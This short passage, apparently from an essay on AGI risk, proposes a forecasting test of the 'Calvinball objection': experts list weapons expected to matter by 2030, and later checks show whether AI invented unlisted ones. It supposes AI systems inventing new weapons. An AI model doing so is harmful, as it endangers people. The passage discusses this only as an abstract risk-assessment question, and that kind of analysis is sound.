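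A forecasting exercise could measure how much the Calvinball objection leaves out. Experts today could list every weapon they expect to matter in 2030. If most of the weapons that turned out to matter were on the list, it would be reasonable to judge AGI mainly by capabilities people can already describe. If many were missing, and AI had invented them, skeptics would have to give much more weight to weapons nobody can yet name.
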